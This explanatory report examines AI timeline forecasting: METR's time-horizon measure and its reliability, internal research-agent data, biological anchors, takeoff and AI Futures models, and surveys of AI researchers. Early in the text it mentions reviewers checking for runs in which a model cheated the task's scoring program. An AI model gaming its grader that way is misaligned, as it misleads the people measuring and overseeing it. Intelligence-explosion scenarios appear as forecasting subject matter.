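1. METR assembles self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Until May 2026 it used 228 of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute, 157 longer tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, and five research-engineering projects.
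2. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, typically about four times per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in 1 hour and the other in 4, the length is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours.
3. Each model attempts every task six times without help. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.
4. METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
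5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that its success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Every doubling of the length lowers the left-hand side by β.

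Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.5. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success rise from 0 to 1 and the chance of success is 73%. For a 16-hour task, it is 27%. An 80% chance of success requires log-odds of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2), which means tasks 2.8 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 35 minutes long.

METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of human labour the model can replace at a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the length of time the model can work alone, but the model usually does the work several times faster than a person. The hours are those of professionals who have about five years' experience on average but have never seen the project before, so METR compares a 2-hour task to 2 hours' work by a new hire or a freelance contractor.

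Repeating a short task does not increase the time horizon it requires. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Likewise, Upstart's 390,000 automated loans in a quarter required only a very short time horizon, because each loan was a separate short task.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that would reach infinity on a particular date).

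The models soon began to exceed what the tasks could reliably measure. After METR enlarged the set in January 2026, the set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the others. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

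METR's figures for November 2026 are up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They come from new, harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced, and cover only the tasks with checkable answers. According to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, extending the older trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

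The pace picked up in 2024, around when companies introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three measures of AI progress, but these measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter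 than they are and could bias the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian raise the more basic problem that equal multiples of human time do not correspond to equal gains in ability. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed this flat stretch long ago, so it affects the interpretation of past progress more than the forecast. But there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks longer than any tested so far.

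### Extending the line to a work-year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times 27 hours. Task length would have to double 6.2 times (log₂ 74) to grow that much. This would take 22 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or 43 months if each takes seven. The table gives the dates for several task lengths, counting from November 20, 2026.

| Task length at 50% success | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
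|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week) | 0.6 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| 10,000 hours (five years) | 8.5 | June 2029 | November 2031 |

An error in the starting point changes the forecast dates less than an error in the doubling time does. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, every date would be later by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster pace. The choice between the two doubling times moves the work-year date by 21 months.

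The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time could get longer or shorter. Part of the speed-up since 2024 came from companies shifting computing power to reinforcement learning, and they can't repeat that shift once reinforcement learning takes up most of training. On the other hand, AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time.

It also assumes that a year-long task is like a 27-hour one, only longer. METR would have to estimate the length of year-long tasks, because hardly anyone would pay several professionals to spend a year each on the same project just to time it. Year-long projects also tend to have features that METR's tasks leave out, such as colleagues who disagree and goals that change halfway through, which would make the forecast dates too early. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* suggests that progress could instead become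 easier beyond a one-year horizon. If people can break even the largest projects into pieces of a year or less, a model with that horizon might be able to do anything that people in its field can do. That depends on how well complex work can be divided, which Drexler and Ngo disagreed about.

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not give a date for autonomous decision-making, because nobody knows which horizon would be enough. An experienced banker might need ten hours of reading and meetings to decide whether to rescue a struggling borrower. If length were the only obstacle, the best public models could already do this more than half the time. But the banker also draws on years of seeing which companies recovered. The time horizon measures how much work a task contains, and doesn't account for this prior knowledge or for how much harm a mistake would do.

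METR also found that time horizons differ between fields, though they follow similar exponential trends, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model could therefore have a horizon of a month in software and a few minutes in another field. For a bank, the table's dates apply at best to writing its software.

### What higher reliability costs

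A 50% success rate is useful when someone can throw away the failures, but it is far too low for decisions that take effect without approval and are hard to reverse.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success depends on length. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (measured in human time), much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of 27-hour tasks, 25% of 54-hour tasks and 12.5% of 81-hour tasks. The length it can manage at a success rate *s* is

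27 × ln *s* ÷ ln 0.5

which gives 8.7 hours at 80% and only 23 minutes at 99%.

Ord's model is the same as the earlier calculation for a decision of 100 independent steps, but uses minutes instead of steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same idea to explain the trend. The error rate per step tends to fall steadily as companies use more computing power. Companies have been increasing computing power exponentially, so the horizon grows exponentially too.

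METR's curve doesn't assume a constant failure rate. It has an additional parameter for steepness, as *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out, so it can follow the data more closely. METR's measured 80% horizons have been considerably shorter than Ord's model would predict:

- GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. A constant failure rate would give 77 seconds at 80%, but METR's figure was 37 seconds.
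- In February 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours. A constant failure rate would give 4 hours 40 minutes at 80%, but METR's figure was 1 hour 3 minutes. (METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March, and the 50% figure came down to about 12 hours.)

The next table applies both approaches to a model with a 27-hour horizon. The last two columns use METR's type of curve, with the steepness that these figures imply for each model.

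| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Curve as steep as GPT-4's | Curve as steep as Claude Opus 4.6's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.4 hours | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 seconds |

METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The 16 seconds in the bottom row is therefore not a measurement, and it probably reflects the shape of the curve more than the performance of any real model. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is another reason to distrust the curve at short task lengths. The 80% row is more reliable, and there the constant failure rate looks too optimistic.

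The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's model treats failure as random and possible on any task. Voting can correct random failures but not consistent ones, so a company that builds a decision-maker out of such AI systems would need to know beforehand which tasks they can't do.

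METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects the same at higher reliability. If so, requiring higher reliability delays the date when models can complete tasks of a given length but does not prevent them from getting there. With a constant failure rate, going from 23 minutes to 27 hours at 99% success takes 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at the faster pace. With a success curve as steep as GPT-4's, it takes 8.9 doublings, or 32 months. Models would then finish 27-hour tasks with 99% reliability between autumn 2028 and summer 2029. The February figures for Opus 4.6 do not fit this expectation very well, since the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons was about twice as wide as GPT-4's, but one noisy measurement is weak evidence of a break in the trend.

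### Time horizons on real research work

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in actual work. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google about tasks inside the two companies. Google's data comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the same models at 80% success, benchmark scores imply a horizon 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

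Naam also compares the two companies with the leading models in general, whose benchmark scores on September 1 implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. (This is close to METR's 27 hours only by coincidence, since METR's figure is for 50% success.) The 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which works out to internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

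The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate, but still very large. Udinmwen reported a 46% success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, so the agents' 50% horizon on this work is probably between two and three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent pace. If AI improves at real research work as quickly as it does on METR's tasks, the work-year date moves from October 2028 to around April 2030. If it improves more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay keeps growing and the original trend line is of little use for forecasting real work.

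OpenAI's numbers are less exact than METR's. According to its September post on research acceleration, OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded, leaves out uncertain outcomes, and sorts tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. METR's agents work alone, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months before the post. If the November figures count assisted successes too, the unassisted horizon of OpenAI's agents is shorter still.

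One of the three objections that Naam's article responds to is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. METR has not published a horizon for every recent model, so Naam uses the missing models' index scores to estimate what METR would have found. The conversion is fragile, because an error of five doublings would remove the whole 33-fold gap. METR's November results suggest that the conversion gives horizons that are too long. By the estimates in the table above, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of between 2 and 8.7 hours, well short of Naam's 26.7 hours. Using those estimates, the gap between the leading models and OpenAI's 12 minutes falls from 133-fold to between 10-fold and 43-fold. Naam could fairly answer that forecasters make the same conversion, so their charts have the same fault.

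Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which compare those companies with the best model from anyone. It can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare results from the same model. But Anthropic's agents might do much better at real work than its rivals', in which case Naam's conclusion would not hold for the company that matters most to a forecast of the earliest date. Naam has hardly any data from Anthropic and criticises the company for this. The redactions in METR's assessment also prevent outsiders from checking.

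Even a modest share of impossible tasks could account for much of the 33-fold gap at 80%, but for little of the tenfold gap at 50%. Researchers sometimes ask an agent for things that nobody could deliver, for instance because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of requests are like this, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests (0.80 ÷ 0.85). This would make the 80% horizon 6.5 times shorter on a curve as steep as GPT-4's, and 14 times shorter on one as steep as Claude Opus 4.6's. The 50% horizon would shrink by a factor of two at most. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

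Whether to exclude such requests depends on the purpose. They are a poor measure of an agent's skill, and a human colleague would fail at them too. But a bank that hands over decisions will also hand over some problems with no good solution, and needs a system that recognises them.

Differences in how the two organisations count hours may also explain part of the gap. METR's times come from people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the company's code, the same task will look shorter in OpenAI's data. If newcomers take three times as long, that would account for a threefold gap. The slow growth since June may also understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI reports that its researchers are delegating higher-level and longer tasks as the agents improve, so the agents could be getting better while their success rate at a given task length hardly changes.

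OpenAI's researchers rely on agents anyway. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them, and the research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. With an 80% horizon of around 12 minutes, the agents are worth using mainly because researchers can easily check the results and discard the bad ones, whereas a bank can't discard a loan it has already made. High-level planning, the part of research closest to an open-ended decision, was still a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. The agents may plan badly, or researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

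## Forecasting from models of computing power and research speed

A trend line like METR's shows how fast AI has improved but not why. Forecasters can also start from the causes of progress, mainly computing power and research effort, and estimate when these will be enough to produce AI of a given ability. In 2020 the best-known model of this kind gave a date around 2050, and its best-known successor now gives dates in 2027.

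### Biological anchors

The first influential model was Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model", then projected when a developer could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* describes this as a single trained model that, run as many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

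Nobody knows how much computation it would take to create a general intelligence. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that one is possible, and asked how much computation went into producing it. The possible answers are called "biological anchors". The lowest is the computation one brain performs between birth and age 32, and the highest is the computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. Most of the others assume a neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how long they assume it takes during training to find out whether a change to the network improved it.

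| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Weight | Affordable if growth is 3.6 times a year | Affordable if growth is 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Brain-like network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-like network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
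| Brain-like network, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The last two columns come from a simplified calculation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. The calculation assumes that "effective compute", the computation a developer can afford multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows by a factor *g* each year. A training run of *C* operations then becomes affordable after ln(*C*/10^23) ÷ ln *g* years. For the anchor with the most weight, *C* is 300 billion times what GPT-3 needed, so if *g* is 3.6, the wait is 26.4 ÷ 1.28, or about 21 years.

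Cotra's full calculation gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. This median is later than the table's 2041 partly because Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and never to exceed 1% of the largest economy's output. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the medians under Cotra's other assumptions, from 2040 for the most aggressive to 2090 for the most conservative.

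This model suits the general-intelligence route because it forecasts only when AI will cross one threshold. It leaves out weaker systems, even if they could take over bank lending or half of AI research sooner. It also assumes that the AI arrives as soon as the training run becomes affordable. Cotra thought this made arrival by an early date look too likely, since regulation and other obstacles could cause delays, and arrival by a late date look too unlikely, since researchers would probably have found other methods by then.

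### Why the date moved

In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, mainly because the target was lower. Cotra had earlier pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, but now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because AI could then develop the remaining capabilities. That target is much closer to the accumulation route.

The larger error was about algorithms. Blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that Cotra expected better algorithms to make training 1.3 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI later put the figure at 3 times. Over ten years, these rates compound to gains of about 14-fold and 59,000-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which efficiency rose about 1.7-fold a year, and had assumed that progress towards a transformative model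 would be slower. It was faster, probably because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for image classifiers. Cotra had warned that this was the least researched part of the model.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. In the table, changing the growth rate from 3.6 to 10.7 brings the heaviest anchor forward by ten years, which suggests that the growth rate mattered more for the central date. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, since the dates span 23 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. The lifetime anchor does look too low, because its date has passed without anything like a second Industrial Revolution, but nobody can test the others yet.

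### From one threshold to a series of milestones

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) kept the link between ability and computation but replaced the single threshold with a gradual process. Davidson mainly estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later.

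These milestones are defined by the share of work that AI can do, regardless of which systems do it, so they fit the accumulation route better. In Davidson's model, partly capable AI also speeds up the research that produces its successors. Most of this acceleration comes late. By the bottleneck formula, AI that instantly did 20% of research work would make research at most 1.25 times as fast, while AI that instantly did 80% could make it five times as fast.

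Adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Anyone can repeat this sort of exercise on the website described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which runs Epoch AI's code for the model.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the milestones names and dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out three stages:

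1. AI takes over programming. This stage leads to the Automated Coder, AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. AI takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.
3. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI improves itself through TED-AI to superintelligence.

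In the model, research effort is research taste (the quality of research choices) multiplied by the number of experiments, so doubling either one doubles research effort. Software then improves according to an equation like the earlier one for compounding progress.

An Automated Coder could leave people to decide what to build, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to make open-ended, high-stakes decisions itself, such as which idea should get a month of computing time. If a system can make such decisions without matching people at everything else, the model describes the strong form of the accumulation route, at least within AI research.

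The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its model for *AI 2027* had, largely because the project by then expected less help from AI before that point. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The change came partly from faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, after seeing how good Claude Opus 4.6 was. That cut alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

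### Extrapolating coding uplift

Because nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* today, the excess doubles every *T* months and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

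*T* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months, from mid-August 2026 to May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
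|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.6 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 4.25 | March 2030 |
| Threshold is 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.89 | April 2030 |

The threshold of 32 comes from the full AI Futures Model, and it delays the result by only four months. Today's uplift has a larger effect. The figure of 4 was the average in an April survey of Anthropic staff, while an experiment by METR found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The excess over 1 is five times as large for an uplift of 1.2 as for 1.04, which makes a difference of nearly a year.

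The doubling time also depends on surveys. Anthropic's employees reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Overstatement by employees doesn't affect the doubling time if they always inflate the excess by the same factor, but makes it too short if they have become more enthusiastic over the year.

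All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices. Their overall forecasts also allow for factors the model leaves out.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
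|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters thought that coding could be automated very soon, and their early dates are within five months of each other. They disagreed far more about how long it might take if something went wrong, and their late dates are 40 years apart.

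### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again, because it implied that AI alone had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. However, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%.

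The November update uses five simple models and a filtered version of the AI Futures Model to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
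| Extend the growth in how much uplift each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Filtering runs the model many times with different inputs and keeps only the runs that match the new evidence. If Kokotajlo's version had produced 10,000 simulated futures, fewer than 400 would have reached a 1.7-fold effect by November, and the forecast would come from runs like those. Also requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026 makes the forecast dates later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than is typical of runs that match only the November figure.

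This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound and one of its less likely futures has come true. But a result outside 96% of the model's predictions also suggests that the model may be wrong, and then the surviving runs may be wrong about 2027 too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. The simple models provide some protection because they don't share the full model's structure, but they share much of their evidence, which comes largely from Anthropic. Three of them also leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late, while inflated self-reports would make the dates too early.

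All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. For example, if a Superhuman AI Researcher had a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that delayed it past 2027 would reduce the overall chance to 45%. The authors call for an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to align such a system.

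### Objections to the 2027 forecasts

The 1.7-fold figure depends heavily on one partly redacted report. METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share is 80%, as METR guessed, the effect from AI would be between 1.2 (1.3^0.8) and 2.4 (3^0.8) times. The lower value would have been much closer to the August model's forecast than 1.7 was.

AI's share of the speedup is just as uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that doubling the computing power for experiments, relative to its trend, would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI helped researchers no more than before. METR did not rule this out.

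Tadepalli also rejects the uplift that Anthropic's employees report, which had reached 12 by October. Even an uplift of 7 would mean that the company would be better off losing 91% of its computing power for experiments than giving up its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under Greenblatt's exponents, that loss reduces progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85% of its former rate. Work that is 1.34 times as fast would make up for it, because 1.34^0.55 × 0.85 is about 1. An uplift of 1.34 is far below 7 or 12, although it comes from a different company. It is also the benefit over an earlier model that was already useful, so the uplift over no AI must be higher.

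The August formula is also a reason to doubt the self-reports. If the uplift is 12, the excess is 11 and needs only 0.8 doublings to reach 19, so an Automated Coder would arrive within about four months. That would be very soon for AI that still needs people for the most important parts of training. Either the employees overestimate their uplift or the threshold of 20 is too low.

Other forecasters accept that dates should move earlier, but by less. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The acceleration happened without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps. But a shortage of computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace,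 and METR's findings don't test that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommended that independent institutions test influential models of this kind as thoroughly as they test climate models. Outsiders can change the inputs to the AI Futures Model on its website, but only someone with access to AI companies' records can check whether the inputs are right.

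The step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI has the least evidence behind it. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more of the same kind of progress, so faster AI research brings both dates forward. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress usually dispute this step, because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and METR's report has no evidence about it. A Superhuman AI Researcher could run thousands of experiments on new training methods in a month, but it would have to wait years to find out which struggling borrowers a bank was right to rescue. It might get around this by learning from old loan records or by finding methods that need much less experience. If it can't, AI could be making the most important decisions in AI research well before it can make the hardest decisions in banking.

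## Forecasting from surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

The inputs to the AI Futures Model, such as how much uplift an Automated Coder corresponds to, are partly guesses. Forecasters can also ask people for a date without using a model. Researchers can answer a survey once, panellists can answer the same question every few months, and users of a forecasting platform or betting market can change their forecasts at any time.

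### A survey that asked about both routes

In summer 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences, two in Stockholm and one in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. The table gives the median forecast years for AI that can do a given share of paid human tasks, using either many systems together or a single system.

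| Scenario | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 2033 | 2051 | 2078 |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

Requiring a single system delays the 90% scenario by seven or eight years. Raising the share of tasks from 50% to 90% adds 15 years, and raising it to 99% adds another 25. These researchers evidently thought the number of tasks mattered more than whether one system had to do them all. At 99%, the median is the same with or without the single-system requirement. Respondents may have thought that anything able to do nearly every human task would have to be general anyway, or they may have given "50 years" as a convenient answer to a very hard question.

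The 2028 date is probably the closest thing in any survey to a forecast for the accumulation route. But it is a forecast of when AI could feasibly do half of all paid tasks, and those tasks might not include any open-ended decisions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues turned answers into a forecast by fitting a smooth curve through each person's three dates, then taking the median probability for every year. AI Impacts, which runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, averages the probabilities instead. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2045 at 70%, 50% and 3%. The median is 50%, so 2045 is the group's 50% date. The average is 41%, so averaging the same answers gives a later 50% date.

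Averaging the dates themselves works badly. For 90% of tasks, the mean date for a 50% chance was 65 years away for many systems collectively but 61 for one system. The collective date should not be later, because one system that could do 90% of tasks would also satisfy the collective version. A few people gave enormous numbers, and the analysis accepted anything up to 5,000 years.

The results also varied by conference. The Prague meeting was about human-level AI, and its attendees expected the 90% and 99% scenarios in roughly half the time that other respondents did, after adjustment for occupation, region and gender. The difference for the 50% scenario was smaller, about a third, and could have been due to chance. People who choose to attend a conference on human-level AI presumably think it is worth preparing for, so a survey's forecast can shift a good deal depending on who answers.

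No later survey seems to have repeated the split between narrow and broadly capable systems, so nobody can say how researchers' views on the two routes have changed since 2018, only how their views on the end point have. A repeat would need new wording, because the leading models now fit neither category.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The table shows the first three surveys' 50% dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour.

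| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the obvious explanation for the HLMI forecast moving 13 years earlier. Some of the shift could also come from a change in respondents, because at least 2,040 of the 2,778 people who answered in 2023 had not taken part in 2022.

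AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance reaches a fixed level, such as 50%, and others for the chance by a fixed year. It calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. Both should produce the same curve, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts combines the answers from both framings, which is sensible but doesn't show which framing is closer to what people believe.

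### Why two similar questions differ by 69 years

Researchers forecast full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, 69 years later than HLMI, which covers every task. But jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job, and full automation of labour should not come later than HLMI.

Each respondent gets only one of the questions, which is one reason nobody notices the contradiction. In 2023, 774 people answered the question about labour. They first had to consider particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and this probably brought difficult cases to mind. "Every task" may suggest a series of tests, while "every occupation" suggests jobs such as surgeon and judge, which laws or customers might reserve for humans. The instructions asked only about feasibility, but respondents may not have followed them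 closely.

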